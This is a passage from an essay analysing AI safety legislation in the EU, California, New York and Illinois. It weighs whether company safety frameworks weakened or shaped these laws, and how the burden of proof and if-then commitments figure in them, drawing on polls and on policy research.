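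The critic and the defender were partly counting the same laws differently. The critic classed the European AI Act as direct regulation because its duties apply as soon as a developer is covered, whether or not anyone has found a dangerous capability. The defender looked at what covered developers are expected to do under the code, which is largely to set thresholds, test models and add safeguards. Both descriptions are accurate because the European rules combine an unconditional duty to assess risks with conditional safeguards. The rules therefore don't show that either approach is more popular.

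The critic's examples show that some politicians wanted direct regulation, but not that they could enact it. When the critic and the defender debated, Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047 and Sanders's moratorium was only a proposal. The defender's examples did become law, but partly because they required less of companies, so counting enacted laws will favour whichever approach the industry resists least.

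Polls suggest that many Americans would accept a stricter default than their lawmakers have adopted. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 64 percent wanted superintelligence to wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project that covered AI in general, found that 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

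This does not contradict Karnofsky, who was judging policymakers, not the public. People can favour a rule in a survey without caring enough to vote on it, and neither question asked them to give up a product they already use. The Gallup question is also less relevant to the burden of proof, because someone can want safety rules without wanting developers to prove safety in advance.

Still, his judgement fits some policymakers better than others. The legislatures of California and New York both voted to forbid releases that would create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. These bans were weaker than a requirement to prove safety, but much stronger than what either state ended up with. One governor vetoed the ban, and the other negotiated its removal.

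### Whether regulation should wait for evidence

Some opponents of stricter laws argue that AI policy should rest on evidence, and that there is too little evidence of catastrophic risk to justify restricting developers. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that governments will systematically neglect certain risks if they demand too much of it before acting.

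The available evidence about AI risks is skewed because companies choose what to disclose about their own systems, and researchers can study familiar, measurable harms much more easily than unprecedented ones. A government that waits for strong evidence may therefore act on biased hiring software long before it acts on loss of control of AI, regardless of which is the greater danger.

The three researchers also point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation. These cases show that an industry can benefit from uncertainty for decades if the government has to resolve it before acting, but people who ask for evidence about AI aren't necessarily acting in bad faith.

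They conclude that the first laws should help governments find and study the risks, for example by requiring developers to document their systems and report incidents. The state laws look considerably better by this standard than as rules about the burden of proof. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California, and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Researchers will also be able to compare the assessments that developers publish. But a state could collect alarming reports for years without having any power to stop a release.

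During the earlier debate over SB 1047, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, had argued instead that if-then commitments are a way to prepare for dangers before there is evidence of them, because experts, companies and governments would agree on the restrictions in advance.

Deciding in advance can save a lot of time. *Transformer* warned that lawmakers might be too late if they waited for a model to cross a tripwire and then took another 24 months to pass a law. New York's experience suggests that 24 months was a reasonable figure. The Senate bill dates from March 2025, and the final law takes effect 21 months later, in January 2027. Developers released several generations of models in that time.

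*Transformer* saw it as a strength that "no rules kick in until we have evidence that they should", but Wasil objected to this feature. If a test is inconclusive, a conditional rule has no effect unless it also covers uncertainty, as the European code does.

*Transformer* argued that governments should make companies write such commitments and keep them, without dictating their content, because experts knew too little about which capabilities were dangerous and how to test for them. The three states have done roughly this. They require companies to set thresholds, but they have not decided in advance what they will do when a model crosses one. The laws therefore save less time than *Transformer* argued they would. If a company responds too weakly to a dangerous capability, the legislature may still have to pass another law.

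### The laws that nobody can observe

To know whether company policies weakened the law, one would have to compare the enacted laws with those governments would have passed if no company had published a policy. Wasil might expect that governments would have started with something closer to drug approval, while Karnofsky might expect that most would have done nothing, because officials would have had no existing practice to require. The enacted laws are compatible with both views.

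The timing in Europe offers a little evidence. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, when only a few companies had published policies and the first was less than three months old. So they did not need an established industry practice to impose a duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The code came a year and a half later and took much of its detail from company frameworks. This suggests that company policies helped regulators decide how to regulate more than whether to regulate. It does not show whether the code would have been stricter if its drafters had had no company frameworks to draw on.

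Differences among the laws also limit how much credit or blame company policies can take. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union could all read the same policies, yet only the European code requires a developer to find the risks acceptable before it proceeds, and among the states only Illinois requires audits. Something else must explain those differences, such as how much influence the industry had in each place or how accustomed each government was to approving products before sale. Company policies may still have weakened or strengthened all four texts, but comparing the texts with one another could not detect that.

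Lawmakers may also go further. Dario Amodei has proposed a federal law that would let testers block a dangerous model, which goes beyond California's and New York's laws. If Congress passed it, Karnofsky's prediction would look much better than it does now, though it would have taken several years and many models to come true.

Records of how companies lobbied would be more informative than the texts of the laws. There would be direct evidence for Wasil's fear if companies told Hochul's office that their own frameworks made the ban unnecessary, and for Karnofsky's hope if Illinois legislators supported audits because companies had already published standards for an auditor to check. Andrews reports that the industry applied pressure in New York, but not whether it used its safety policies as an argument.
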